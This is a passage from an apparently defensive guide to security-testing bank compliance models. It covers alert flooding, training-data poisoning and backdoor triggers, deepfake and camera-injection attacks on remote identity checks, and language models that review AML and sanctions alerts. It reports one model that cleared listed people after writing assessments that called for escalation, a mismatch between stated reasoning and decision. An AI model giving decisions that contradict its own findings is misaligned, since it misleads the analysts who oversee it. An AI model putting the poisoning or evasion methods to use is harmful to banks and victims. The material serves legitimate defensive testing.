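An attacker can overload the people who review a model's alerts without altering the model or its data. The bank in the running example receives about 417 alerts a month, 50 of them worthy. Suppose its analysts can review 500 a month. If someone causes 2,000 extra alerts in one month, perhaps by sending odd payments to many innocent customers, 1,917 of the 2,417 alerts will remain unreviewed at the end of it. The analysts can then clear only 83 old alerts a month, so the backlog will last about 23 months. If they choose alerts at random, they will review only about ten of the 50 worthy ones in the month of the attack.

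Attackers can also cause false alarms by poisoning training data. In an early attack on spam filters, Nelson and colleagues trained a filter on spam full of words from legitimate emails. The filter then blocked so much legitimate mail that people would have had to stop using it. A compliance team overwhelmed by false alerts might raise the alert threshold or close alerts in bulk, and those hurried decisions could become training labels.

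The bank can prepare for a flood of alerts by grouping those with a common cause, arranging for extra analysts and deciding in advance which alerts to review first. Grouping is risky because a launderer's activity may be hidden among the other alerts. Analysts should still review a random sample from each group, and the bank should keep the unread alerts.

During an outage at a shared vendor, the bank must either hold payments or let them through unchecked. When transaction monitoring happens after payment, the bank can store the payments and score them later. Sanctions screening often has to happen before the money leaves, so the bank needs a backup, even if it is a simple name-matching program that raises more false alarms.

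Clearing the backlog after an outage takes longer than the outage. A vendor that normally uses 80% of its capacity has only a fifth free to catch up, so it needs 20 hours to clear the backlog from a five-hour failure. All its client banks wait in the same queue, so a bank that tests its recovery alone will underestimate how long recovery takes.

### Known incidents and the warnings of 2026

Vassilev and colleagues describe three real poisoning attacks, none of them at a financial firm. Users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay within a day of its release in 2016. Spammers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter. Someone submitted altered ransomware samples to VirusTotal, a service that identifies malicious software, and caused it to misclassify that family of ransomware. All three systems kept learning from material that outsiders supplied. Bank models do this too, but more slowly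 and often with an analyst's decision in between.

Paladini and colleagues used real bank data in their fraud experiments, but ran them in a laboratory. The results show what an attacker could do to a model, but they aren't evidence that anyone has attacked a working bank this way.

Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), which carries a Reuters report from October, describes a hack of South Korean banks. The security company CrowdStrike believes that a person in China probably used a Chinese-developed AI agent and Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code in the hack. The article doesn't describe the hack as an attack on a compliance model.

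Financial supervisors warned for much of 2026 that the newest AI models make such break-ins easier. In May the FCA, the Bank of England and the UK Treasury said in a joint statement that these models already exceed a skilled practitioner's cyber capabilities, and work faster, at greater scale and at lower cost. They told firms to repair vulnerabilities faster and to manage risks from suppliers and open-source software, but said the statement set no new expectations. In July the European Systemic Risk Board, an EU body, and the Bank of England each published reports on the risks of AI models to financial institutions, according to PYMNTS's *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System* (2026).

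The chair of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the global financial system, told ministers and central bank governors in a letter that cyber risk from frontier AI posed the "most immediate concern" (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*). He also urged firms to prepare for disruption that hits many of them at once through shared technology. By October, according to the Reuters report's unnamed sources, US regulators were asking banks how they monitor AI agents and shut them down, and European supervisors were pressing for better recovery plans.

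These warnings are about hacking in general, but they should influence how a bank protects its models. A hacker who gets into the case database can read the list of SARs without membership inference, and can change labels without making any payments. Most banks should therefore work on controlling access to that database before they consider specialised defences against poisoning.

### A security test plan

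The bank in the running example could combine these tests:

| Test | Would catch | Would not catch |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance check of records and labels | Data that someone added or changed outside the normal process | Payments a criminal really made, or a false verdict entered in the normal way |
| Retraining without a suspect source | A source that shifts the scores of particular customers | Corruption spread over many sources |
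| Trigger search | Short triggers with fixed values | Triggers that use many features or vary between records |
| Query limits and logs | Bulk copying from one account | Slow copying through several accounts, or theft of the file |
| Signed model files | A file that someone replaced or altered after signing | Poisoning before the file was signed |
| Access reviews | People and programs with rights they don't need | Misuse by someone who needs the access |
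| Membership tests with planted records | Leaks that the tested attacks can exploit | Leaks that only a stronger attack would reveal |
| Penetration tests | Weak points that hired attackers find | Weak points they don't try, or that appear later |

A provenance check needs a history showing where each record came from, who labelled it and who has changed it since. The bank can sample 200 training labels and trace each one back to the original case file. If 15 of 25,000 labels had been altered, this sample would probably miss all 15, so the bank should check every label for its rarest crimes.

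To test a suspect analyst's influence, developers retrain the model without that analyst's cases and compare the alerts. Removing any cases will change some alerts, so developers should also retrain the model without equally large random sets of other analysts' cases. If removing the suspect's cases brings back alerts on 31 of 40 connected accounts, and the random removals bring back two or three, the bank has good reason to reopen the suspect's cases. But if the suspect handled all the cases of one crime, the comparison can't show whether the alerts changed because corrupt cases were removed or because the model lost legitimate examples.

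In a trigger search, testers take cases that raise an alert and look for a change to a few features that suppresses nearly all the alerts. With 50 features and ten possible values for each, there are 500 single-feature triggers, 122,500 with two features and 19.6 million with three. Trying every three-feature trigger on 600 cases means computing almost 12 billion scores, so testers may have to search only part of the space. They also have to judge whether a trigger they find is a backdoor, since a feature such as regular payments to the tax office may lower many scores for good reason. Vassilev and colleagues cite a proof that, without further assumptions about the attack, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature of the data.

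Signing a model file attaches a cryptographic code that no longer matches if anyone changes the file. The bank should sign the version it will run, after any format conversion, and verify the signature each time the system loads the file. A vendor's signature proves only that the file came from the vendor, so the bank still has to test what is in it.

Penetration testers should work in a copy of the live system and have specific targets, such as changing one label, replacing the model file and reading one planted SAR. They should run the test twice, once starting with an outsider's access and once with an ordinary analyst's. The results will become outdated quickly if new AI models keep finding software flaws faster, so the bank should repeat the test after major changes to the system as well as once a year.

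## Faked faces and documents in identity checks

A launderer who can open accounts in other people's names has less to fear from transaction monitoring. If the bank closes one account, the launderer can switch to another, and the person named on it may know nothing about the money. Banks try to prevent this by checking identity when a customer applies. Many applicants never visit a branch, so software has to check from phone pictures whether the passport is genuine and belongs to the applicant.

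A typical remote check has five steps:

| Step | What the system does | What can deceive it |
|---|---|---|
| Document capture | Takes a picture of the document | A forged document held up to the camera, or an image file that never came from the camera |
| Authenticity check | Looks for signs of forgery in the layout, text and security features | A good forgery, or a genuine document that someone stole |
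| Face match | Compares a selfie with the document's photo | A lookalike, a faked face, or a document with a swapped photo |
| Liveness detection | Looks for signs of a living person in front of the camera | A photo, screen or mask, or a generated video |
| Decision | Accepts the applicant, refuses, or refers the case to staff | Altered scores, or a reviewer who waives a step |

*Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) treats the three middle steps as the core of such a system. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (Das, Kumar C and Ramachandra, 2026), a survey of attacks on identity documents, also lists tampering with the system's scores, its log or the answer it returns to the bank. Such tampering requires breaking into the system, but an attacker can submit a faked face or document without a break-in because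 the bank asks every applicant for pictures.

### Why an accurate face match is not enough

*Robust Deepfake Detection for Electronic Know Your Customer Systems Using Registered Images* (2025) describes the check with two functions. FV compares two images and returns "verified" if they show the same face. LD examines a video and returns "detected" if it shows a live person. The system accepts an applicant only if both succeed.

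Suppose an impostor has a victim's passport and submits a generated video of the victim. The face in the video matches the passport photo, so face verification correctly returns "verified", and a more accurate matcher would do the same. Only liveness detection can stop this impostor, and it may fail too, since a generated face can now make whatever movements the system requests. Liveness detection is also insufficient on its own, because only face verification can detect an impostor who shows their own live face.

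The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested the steps of an identity check separately in its Remote Identity Validation Rally. The face-matching round had 16 vendors and 1,632 volunteers, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Ten of the 16 systems met all the minimum standards, according to *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* in the trade publication Biometric Update. Of seven systems that check documents, only one kept both accepted forgeries and rejected genuine documents within the standards. A bank that chose its supplier for accurate face matching would therefore have known little about how well the supplier performed the other steps.

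For the median system, false matches were 11 times as common when the impostor and the victim were demographically similar, and only seven of the 16 systems kept such errors acceptably low. A criminal with many stolen passports will pick one whose owner looks like them, so testers should pair impostors with similar-looking victims.

Errors at each step also accumulate for honest customers. If three steps each accept 95% of genuine users and their errors are independent, the whole check accepts 0.95³, or about 86%. SAIC's *A 'Real' Look at Evaluating Biometric and Identity Systems for Remote Identity* (2026) summarizes an earlier DHS evaluation of 3,024 combinations of document, matching and liveness systems. The median combination accepted only 46% of genuine users, and fewer than 1% of combinations met the targets for both security and ease of use. SAIC sells testing services, so it has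 a commercial interest in bad results. The median also overstates the problem for a careful buyer, because one poor component worsens the results of every combination that includes it.

### Presentation attacks and injection attacks

In a presentation attack, an impostor shows a real camera something false, such as a printed photo, a screen, a mask or a counterfeit passport. In an injection attack, the impostor bypasses the camera and feeds false images into the system.

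Many defences against presentation attacks look for physical traces. For example, a photographed screen often shows moiré patterns, the wavy bands that appear when the camera's pixel grid overlaps with the screen's. An injected video bypasses the camera, so it may have no such traces. It could even be a genuine recording of the victim, with real signs of life.

Conversely, defences against injection can miss physical fakes. *Virtual camera detection* (2025) describes a method that tries to detect when software has replaced a phone's or computer's camera. The method uses no visual cues from the video, so it would not detect a mask held in front of a real camera. The paper therefore presents it as a complement to liveness detection.

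In a hypothetical test, liveness detection stops 98% of presentation attacks but only 40% of injection attacks, while a camera check stops 90% of injection attacks and no presentation attacks. If the two checks' misses are unrelated, adding the camera check to liveness detection reduces the share of injection attacks that succeed from 60% to 6% (0.60 × 0.10). The share of presentation attacks that succeed stays at 2%.

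The two kinds of attack also have separate test standards. ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers presentation attacks, and the European specification CEN/TS 18099 covers injection attacks. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026) explains that a third document, ETSI TS 119 461, now requires independent injection testing for identity checks by European trust services, such as electronic signature providers. A vendor's certificate under the ISO standard alone therefore does not show that its product can detect injected video.

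### The two error rates

Testers measure security with the attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) and convenience with the bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER):

APCER for one attack type = attacks of that type accepted / attacks of that type attempted

BPCER = genuine users rejected / genuine users who tried.

For one type of attack, 1 − APCER is the same measure as recall in transaction monitoring. It is easier to measure in identity checks because testers make the attacks themselves and know the right answer for each.

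Testers should report APCER for the worst attack type, not the average. Suppose they try 1,000 attacks on a system:

| Attack type | Attempts | Accepted | APCER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed photo | 500 | 5 | 1% |
| Photo on a screen | 400 | 8 | 2% |
| Mask | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 53 | 5.3% |

An impostor who knows the system's weakness will wear a mask and succeed four times in ten. The 5.3% average applies only to an impostor who picks attacks in the same proportions as the tester, and the tester can change it by changing those proportions. If the tester used only 20 masks and the same system accepted eight of them, the average would be 21 / 920 = 2.3%. A good mask costs far more than a printout, so the attack type with the highest APCER may also be the rarest. That is a reason to report the cost of each attack next to its APCER, not to average the rates.

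A perfect score on one attack type also doesn't show that the true error rate is zero. If none of 300 attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be about 1%, by the same calculation as for a sample that finds no missed cases. Many tests are smaller. *A Novel Active Solution for Two-Dimensional Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2022) describes a test under the ISO standard with 150 fake and 50 genuine samples from six people. Even if such a test found no errors, the true APCER could be 2% and the true BPCER 6%. The uncertainty is larger than these figures suggest because samples from the same person are not independent trials.

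### Government tests of liveness detection

The liveness round of the DHS rally, whose results came out in March 2026, tested six active and 12 passive systems. An active system asks the user to do something, such as blink or turn their head, while a passive one only analyses a photo or video. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that eight of the 12 passive systems met the minimum standard for accepting genuine users, but only one met the standard for stopping attacks. Three of the six active systems met the standard for stopping attacks.

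The best results were good, though they differ in what they sacrifice:

| System | Genuine users rejected | Attacks accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Passive system from Paravision | Under 0.5% | 1.7% |
| Active system from Idemia Public Security | 4.8% | 3.3% |
| Another active system | 6% | 0% |

The last system narrowly failed the test because it rejected more than the 5% of genuine users that DHS allowed. A bank that cares more about stopping impostors than about avoiding complaints might still prefer it. DHS published the results under code names, and Paravision and Idemia identified themselves afterwards. Vendors with bad results have no reason to identify themselves, so a bank should ask its supplier for its code name. The round tested only presentation attacks, so even a system that did well would need testing against injection attacks.

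Howard and colleagues, whose work DHS sponsored, studied how conditions affect genuine users. In September 2024, 634 paid volunteers took selfies on three phone models. All of them used an app that took the picture automatically, and about half also took pictures with a staff member's help, in office light and in near darkness. The researchers ran the pictures through nine commercial passive systems, which the vendors had set to reject 1% of genuine users. For each system they used the result from its worst phone, for much the same reason that testers report the worst attack:

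| Condition | Systems that rejected under 3% on every phone | Average rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Office light, staff help | 7 of 9 | 4% |
| Automatic capture | 4 of 9 | 8% |
| Low light, staff help | 1 of 9 | 14% |

One system rejected no users in office light. In low light, it rejected 66% of the same kind of users on an iPhone 14 and 4% on a Samsung Galaxy S22. A bank that tested it only in office light, or only on the Samsung, would have expected few problems.

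This is strong evidence about convenience, but the study included no attacks, so a system that accepted everyone would have ranked first. The findings still matter for security because, as Howard and colleagues warn, when a fragile system turns away too many honest customers, its owner may loosen the settings, which weakens detection even in good light.

Earlier tests had similarly uneven results. In 2023, Ngan, Grother and Hom evaluated passive software for NIST in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*. The test covered 82 algorithms from 45 developers and nine types of attack, according to Identity Week's *Two NIST studies evaluate face recognition software*. No algorithm detected every type, although combining several improved the results. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that in the DHS evaluation before the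 rally, one system made errors on 88% of attacks with screens and printouts, while the median error rate was 2%. Two active and two passive systems stopped every attack.

Error rates for genuine users can also differ between demographic groups. In a study of five commercial checks with 3,991 people, summarized by the Digital Government Hub, two products treated demographic groups equally and two did worse for certain groups. Testers should therefore report BPCER by group, as they would false alarms in transaction monitoring.

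### Newly generated documents

In the recent evidence, document checking is the weakest step. The DHS rally tested systems on genuine documents from Maryland and California and on forgeries supplied by a government laboratory. One system rejected only 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.8% of the forgeries, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. Another rejected over 97% of genuine documents and still accepted more than 10% of forgeries, so it accepted forgeries at over three times the rate of genuine documents.

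For legal reasons, researchers can't easily publish altered passports for testing forgery detectors. For *FantasyID*, Korshunov, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) instead designed identity cards that don't imitate those of any real country. They printed 362 cards with real people's faces, captured each with two phones and a scanner, and made altered copies with swapped faces or changed text. They then tested four published forgery detectors, setting each detector's threshold at a 10% false positive rate on one part of the data and measuring errors on another. All four had a false negative rate close to 50%.

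Korshunov and colleagues count genuine images as the positives, so their figure means that the detectors rejected about half of the genuine images at a threshold meant to let through a tenth of the forged ones. A reader used to the opposite convention would conclude that half of the forgeries got through. Reporting APCER and BPCER avoids this confusion. Part of the test data used card designs that were absent when the researchers set the thresholds, which may explain some of the errors. The detectors were also general-purpose tools not trained on identity cards, so the result doesn't show how commercial products would perform.

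Das and colleagues found a similar weakness with fully generated cards. They tested publicly available models on a kind of card the models had not been trained on, at settings that favour security over convenience. Even the best models accepted more than 25% of the fakes. A bank whose supplier reports much better figures should ask whether the test included forgeries from generators that the supplier had not trained on.

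A general-purpose AI model may not be much help in detecting faked documents. *IDSPACE* (2026) presents a program that generates documents for testing identity checks. Its developers showed GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, a few real and generated examples and asked it to classify others as real or generated. Its accuracy was between 52% and 59%, where guessing would give about 50%. The low accuracy could be due to the quality of the generated documents, the limits of the model, or both, and newer models may do better.

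### What authorities have documented

FinCEN (2024) warned in November that banks had been filing more suspicious activity reports (SARs) about suspected deepfakes since 2023. Criminals had altered or generated pictures for driving licences and passports, and some had combined them with stolen or invented personal details. They had used these identities to open accounts, where they received and laundered the proceeds of other frauds, including cheque and loan fraud. FinCEN's evidence comes from SARs, so it shows what banks suspected, and FinCEN gives no count of the accounts.

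The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) gathered accounts from police at a meeting in June 2025. Its *Horizon Scan Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes* reports that criminals in one unnamed jurisdiction merged details of victims and suspects into hybrid identities, opened bank accounts with them and got past face recognition. In another case, fraudsters used deepfakes to pass the identity checks for cryptocurrency wallets. Europol, the EU's police agency, told the meeting that ready-made tools now let unskilled offenders impersonate people to get past security systems, while skilled offenders use AI to run fraud and laundering for organised crime. In the paper's best-known type of case, a faked video conference was used to deceive an employee, which cost the company $25 million but did not involve an identity check.

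Das and colleagues also describe the criminal case of OnlyFake, a website that sold pictures of fake passports and driving licences for about $15 each. Its operator pleaded guilty after selling more than 10,000. No one has reported how many of those pictures were successfully used to open an account.

These reports establish that the attacks happen and sometimes succeed, but not how often. Vendors' figures don't establish this either, because they count only the fakes that the software detects. If a vendor improves its software to detect 80% of fakes instead of 40%, it will report twice as many fakes even if criminals submit the same number as before. Such figures can still help testers choose which attacks to test next.

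### Weighing the defences

Checking the capture device is the most direct defense against injection. FinCEN notes that some products flag third-party webcam plugins, which can play recorded video as if it were live. Another approach is to check whether the phone's motion-sensor readings match those expected from a person taking a selfie. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics* collected 375 recordings from 30 people to test this, but it used stand-ins for attacks, such as a stationary phone, and its developers say that this was not a complete injection test. There is therefore still little evidence that the method would stop a determined impostor.

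Document chips protect much better against forged pictures. The chip in a passport holds cryptographically signed data, and a forger can't reproduce the signature by making a better image. Das and colleagues caution that chips need a suitable reader, that many remote checks can't use them, and that an impostor may be able to relay signals from a genuine chip held elsewhere. A chip also doesn't show who is holding the passport, so the bank still needs the face match and liveness detection.

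A second channel, such as a code sent to a phone, protects existing accounts better than new ones because it works better if the bank already knows how to reach the real person. FinCEN recommends multifactor authentication, but someone who invents an identity usually chooses its phone number too, and so receives the code. Europol described malware that copies enough of a victim's digital identity to get around a second factor.

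All three defences are much less useful if the bank offers an easier route to people who can't use them. If 70% of applicants use a chip and the rest may send photographs, impostors will send photographs. FinCEN describes applicants who claim repeated technical glitches during a live check or ask to switch to another means of communication. The bank needs an alternative for honest customers with old phones, but it should test that route at least as thoroughly as the main one.

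Human review is often that alternative. FinCEN says that banks often find generated documents when staff re-review account-opening papers, sometimes because an image search finds the photo in an online gallery of generated faces. But it gives no accuracy rate for these reviews, and we can't tell from the fakes that staff found how many they missed.

A bank can measure this itself. Suppose it receives 100,000 applications, 200 of them fake, and its software refers 90% of the fakes and 3% of the genuine applicants to staff. Reviewers then see 180 fakes among 3,174 cases. Overall accuracy is a useless measure here, as it is in transaction monitoring. If reviewers approve one fake in five, 36 get through in addition to the 20 the software missed. Compared with rejecting every referred application, human review would let most of the 2,994 genuine applicants through but nearly triple the number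 of successful impostors.

The bank can measure how often reviewers approve fakes by mixing known fakes into their queue without telling them. If they approve 60 of 300, the true rate is probably between 16% and 25%. The bank should use several kinds of fake and report the highest approval rate here as well.

Some impostors will pass every check, so the bank should keep looking for them after the account opens. FinCEN reports that banks found some deepfake documents only after noticing other warning signs, such as a login from an unlikely place, rapid payments through a new account, or coordinated activity across several accounts. When staff confirm such a case, they should run the pictures originally submitted through the current identity check. If the check still accepts them, the bank can add them to its tests as an example of a real attack.

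## Language models that review alerts

An analyst usually has to gather records and write up the result of an alert, whether it concerns a payment, a name or a passport photo. Banks now give part of this work to large language models, programs trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word. The models can summarise a customer's activity, compare names and draft the narrative of a SAR, the section that explains in prose what the bank found suspicious. The industry calls the system an agent if the model can also look up records and take further steps by itself.

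Firms differ in how much they let these systems decide. The Paypers' *FIS AML agent built with Anthropic reaches US banks* (2026) describes a product from FIS, an American supplier of banking software, that runs on Anthropic's Claude models. The product gathers the evidence on an alert, compares it with the customer's normal activity and links each statement to its source record. It only recommends a decision, which an analyst must confirm before the case closes. Amalgamated Bank, which helped to design the product, projects that it will cut the time for first reviews by over 90%.

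Starling Bank, a British online bank, uses an AI agent that investigates transaction-monitoring alerts, writes the audit trail and issues a decision within 17 seconds, according to The Paypers' *Starling Bank deploys AI agent for AML alerts* (2026). Starling has not disclosed how much people review those decisions.

There is little reliable information on how common such systems are. A survey by Hawk, a company that sells compliance software, found that 12% of banks use AI of any kind operationally in case management and investigations, and 9% in regulatory reporting. In the same survey, 31% of institutions reported that individual staff use AI informally in regulatory reporting. A bank's testers may never see this informal use.

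*Supporting A.I. Adoption in Fighting Financial Crime* (2026), from Hong Kong's banking supervisor, the HKMA, states that many institutions already use AI in monitoring and investigation, but it does not distinguish language models from other kinds of AI. Few supervisors could make that distinction, since only 24% of the authorities in a Cambridge survey collect data on the industry's use of AI, according to The Standard's *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns*.

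### Why the earlier tests need changing

The invariance test for shortcuts changed a branch code from 14 to 22 and scored the customer again. A language model has no fixed list of features to change. The branch might appear in an old case note, on a letterhead and in an email address, so the tester has to find and change every mention. Shapley values have the same problem because they divide the score among a list of features.

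The output is also harder to evaluate. A bank can still calculate precision and recall from the model's decisions, but a correct decision may come with a false statement, which an analyst may then copy into a SAR.

A language model can give different answers to the same case on different days because it usually chooses each word partly at random. Developers can set the temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero so that the model always picks the most probable word. This reduces the variation but may not remove it.

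Finally, a vendor can replace the model without telling the bank. A bank can avoid this by downloading an open-weight model and running it unchanged on its own computers. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an American Banker opinion article about new US guidance that excludes generative AI, therefore goes too far when it argues that continuous updates make such tools nearly impossible to validate before launch. But many firms rent the same few models, so one update could change alert reviews at many banks at once. Devdiscourse's *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns* reports that 76% of industry respondents in the Cambridge survey relied on OpenAI.

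### Matching names with sanctions lists

Sanctions screening provides some of the clearest evidence on accuracy because testers can write cases with known answers. Most screening software uses fuzzy matching, which scores how similar two spellings are. It rates "Mellat Insurance Company" and "Mellot Insurance Corp." as similar even if they are different firms.

In a Federal Reserve staff study, *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, Allen and Hatfield (2025) tested whether language models do better. They took 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from the US sanctions lists and paired each separately with an identical copy, a variant of the same name or address, a similar but different one, and an unrelated one. OpenAI's GPT-4o helped write the close variants, which the researchers reviewed. Eight other models then rated all 2,756 pairs from 0 to 100.

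At match thresholds between 80 and 95, the four larger models produced 92% fewer false matches than the best fuzzy method and found 11% more true ones. The four smaller models found just as many true matches and cut false ones by 80%.

Real screening is harder than this test. Half of the pairs were true matches, but nearly all of a bank's customers are unlisted. The names came from ten countries that use the Latin alphabet, and none belonged to a person. Names on the American lists most often come from Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi.

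The models' ratings also clustered near 0 and 100, so moving the threshold barely changed the results. Allen and Hatfield regard this stability as an advantage, but it means a bank could not find many more listed firms by lowering the threshold.

Speed is another obstacle. The larger models took an average of 0.45 seconds per pair, over 10,000 times as long as fuzzy matching. At that rate, comparing one customer with 10,000 listed names one after another would take 75 minutes. Allen and Hatfield therefore suggest using fuzzy matching for the clear cases and a language model for the doubtful ones. This combination cut the average time by 45% with no loss of accuracy.

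In *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, Huyut (2026) tested the next step, in which a model reviews alerts from a name search. Huyut invented 12,200 bank customers. Of these, 1,200 represented people on the British and EU sanctions lists, with names spelled as a Turkish bank might record them. Half of the 1,200 had a small discrepancy in their date of birth, such as a swapped day and month. The other 11,000 customers were not sanctioned, though some shared a name or birthday with a listed person.

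Three open-weight models received each alert with a written policy. They could clear a customer only if the date of birth conflicted with every listed date, small discrepancies aside, or if the name was really a different one. For comparison, a simple program applied only the date rule. For alerts from fuzzy matching, the corrected results were:

| Reviewer | Listed people wrongly cleared (of 1,097) | Innocent customers escalated (of 1,653) |
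|---|---|---|
| Date rule | 0 | 298 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 206 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash Next | 24 | 86 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17 | 7 |

Gemma would save analysts nearly all the unnecessary reviews that the date rule causes. However, it let through about 1.5% of the listed people, and each miss could breach sanctions law.

Huyut decided in advance that a model would pass the safety test if its miss rate was shown to be less than two percentage points above the date rule's. All three models passed at first, but the date rule had missed some listed people, which should have been impossible. Huyut traced this to a programming error that had given 21 listed people conflicting dates. Without those customers, the rule missed nobody and none of the models passed. Testers should include a simple rule like this one, because any mistake it makes points to a fault in the test.

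The models failed for different reasons. DeepSeek's errors came mostly from treating small date discrepancies as conflicts, contrary to the policy. Gemma more often treated a variant spelling as a different name. In 17 of its 24 misses, Qwen assessed both the name and the date in a way that called for escalation, but then cleared the customer. An analyst who read only the assessment would have found nothing wrong. A few lines of ordinary code can catch such contradictions by comparing the stated findings with the decision.

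The two studies are compatible because Allen and Hatfield's models could find matches that fuzzy matching had missed, while Huyut's could only dismiss matches that the search had found. Huyut's search missed 83 of the 1,200 listed people, 62 of them because of Turkish spellings of Arabic names. A bank with many customers whose Arabic names are spelled the Turkish way should improve its search before it considers who reviews the alerts.

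Huyut recommends letting an ordinary program compare the dates and a model judge only the names, but has not tested this combination. Another safeguard is to use two models. *How LLMs are changing screening* (2026), by OpenSanctions, which compiles sanctions data, describes using two models to merge duplicate list entries. One model makes a decision, the second looks for reasons to doubt it, and people settle any disagreement. This helps only when the two models make different mistakes, as Huyut's results suggest they often do.

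### Known answers and repeated runs

A bank can build a similar test for money-laundering alerts from closed cases that analysts investigated thoroughly. It must remove the old closing notes, because the model can copy a verdict such as "no suspicion found" from them. It should also replace names that appeared in the press, since the model's training data may include reports of a conviction.

The bank must also decide how to handle replies that contain no usable decision. In Huyut's pilot, a fourth model, GLM 5.3, returned a readable decision in only 59% of cases because its hidden reasoning used up the space for the answer. Huyut excluded that model and treated the other models' unreadable replies as escalations.

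To measure consistency, testers run the same cases several times with the settings the bank will use. Suppose two models each review 100 alerts that warrant investigation. Model A escalates the same 90 in every run, while Model B has a 90% chance of escalating each alert in each run. Both models have a recall of about 90% in a single run, but they need different fixes.

Running model B three times and escalating a case if any run escalates it would cut its misses from 10% to 0.1%, assuming the runs are independent. Doing the same with model A would change nothing. Three runs of model B would also escalate more innocent alerts, 27% of them if a single run escalates 10%. If the bank relied on single runs instead, two runs of model B would disagree on 18% of the cases that should be escalated, and the bank would struggle to explain to an auditor why it treated identical customers differently.

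### Checking a drafted report

Suppose that a model drafts ten-sentence reports and 95% of its sentences are correct. If errors are independent, the chance that a report is wholly correct is

0.95^10 ≈ 0.60.

Four in ten reports would contain at least one false sentence. About 99% of sentences would have to be correct for nine in ten reports to be entirely correct.

Errors may not be independent. If the model confuses two accounts, it may get every sentence about them wrong. If each report has ten sentences and 95% of all sentences are correct, the share of reports without errors can range from 50%, when no report has more than one error, to 95%, when every sentence in the faulty reports is wrong. The tester should therefore count correct reports as well as correct sentences.

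Counting the unsupported claims in a language model's alert review requires splitting each sentence into separate claims and tracing each to the bank's records. "In March she received 14 transfers from nine people, €61,200 in total" contains four claims, and a program can check all of them, but an analyst has to check a judgment such as "this does not fit her business".

A language model may cite a real source that does not support its claim. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* reports a score of 0.98 for valid citations but 0.88 for support from the evidence, on synthetic money-laundering data. If each report made ten claims, and each claim had an independent 88% chance of being supported, all ten would be supported in only 28% of reports.

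The paper's system retrieves policies, customer records and transactions before the model writes. In stress tests that altered a key fact, it scored 0.76 on whether the recommendation and reasons changed accordingly. The full system, with retrieval and these checks, reached a PR-AUC of 0.75 and did best overall, ahead of the language model alone and a version with retrieval only. This is good evidence for giving the model records to work from, though the test cases were simulated and tidier than real ones.

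Checking each sentence of a report for errors does not reveal whether the report leaves out the one transfer that matters, so an analyst should list the essential facts of each test case before seeing the draft. The consultancy McKinsey claims that AI agents' reports were more complete than analysts' reports when measured against set checklists, according to The Tribune's *Agentic AI can cut banks’ transaction monitoring workload by up to 50%*. A checklist can show that a report gives the customer's source of income, but not whether that source is correct.

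Some systems use a second model to check the first. *Co-Investigator AI* (Naik, Dintakurthi et al., 2025) describes one that checks SAR drafts automatically while human investigators review and revise them. The checker needs its own test, because it may overlook the same errors the first model makes. Testers can plant false amounts, dates and names in good drafts and count how many the checker finds.

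### After a vendor update

The bank should keep a fixed set of test cases, run it again after every update, and compare the results case by case, because similar totals can hide new errors. Suppose the old version decides 460 of 500 cases correctly and the new one 462. The new version may have corrected 30 decisions but made 28 new errors, which might all concern the same type of crime.

The bank can run a smaller set of cases every night to detect unannounced updates. If an update changes 4% of decisions, a set of 50 cases has a 13% chance of showing no change, and a set of 100 has less than a 2% chance. Some decisions will change even without an update, so the bank first has to measure how many normally do.

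The staff who write the instructions for the model should not see the fixed set, or they may tailor the instructions to it. The bank should also add cases of new crimes, while keeping the old cases for comparison.

### Analysts who accept the draft

Many banks rely on an analyst to catch the model's mistakes. Commerzbank's former compliance chief says in the McKinsey report that the bank's team still makes all judgments. The HKMA says banks must be able to explain how they manage a list of risks that includes over-reliance.

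The obvious measure is the override rate, the share of drafts whose recommendation the analyst rejects. By itself it means little. Take two banks where analysts each review 1,000 drafts and reject 40:

| | Wrong drafts | Wrong drafts rejected | Good drafts rejected | Wrong drafts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Bank B | 100 | 30 | 10 | 70 |

Analysts at banks A and B both override 4% of the model's drafts, but bank A's analysts catch every mistake and bank B's catch fewer than a third. A bank can measure how many mistakes its analysts catch by adding drafts with known errors to the queue. The errors should be realistic, such as a wrong account or a missing transfer, and the bank should withdraw the drafts before anyone acts on them.

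Well-written explanations may make the problem worse. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a working system that finds money mules, people who let criminals move money through their accounts. At first, the system gave analysts a score and a chart of Shapley values, which they found slow to interpret. They took to it once a language model turned the charts into short explanations. The paper also cites a finding by Cedro and Martens that over 90% of non-experts rated such explanations as convincing. This helps get analysts to adopt a system, but an explanation can be convincing even when it is false.

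To test whether drafts influence verdicts, the bank can give a random half of the analysts only the records and the other half the records with the draft. If the second group is more likely to close cases that the draft wrongly recommends closing, the analysts are relying on it too much. The bank could then ask them for a provisional verdict before they see the draft, though this would lose some of the time saved. Huyut adds that human checks should concentrate on the alerts a model clears, because nobody else will look at those again.

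### Instructions in customers' own text

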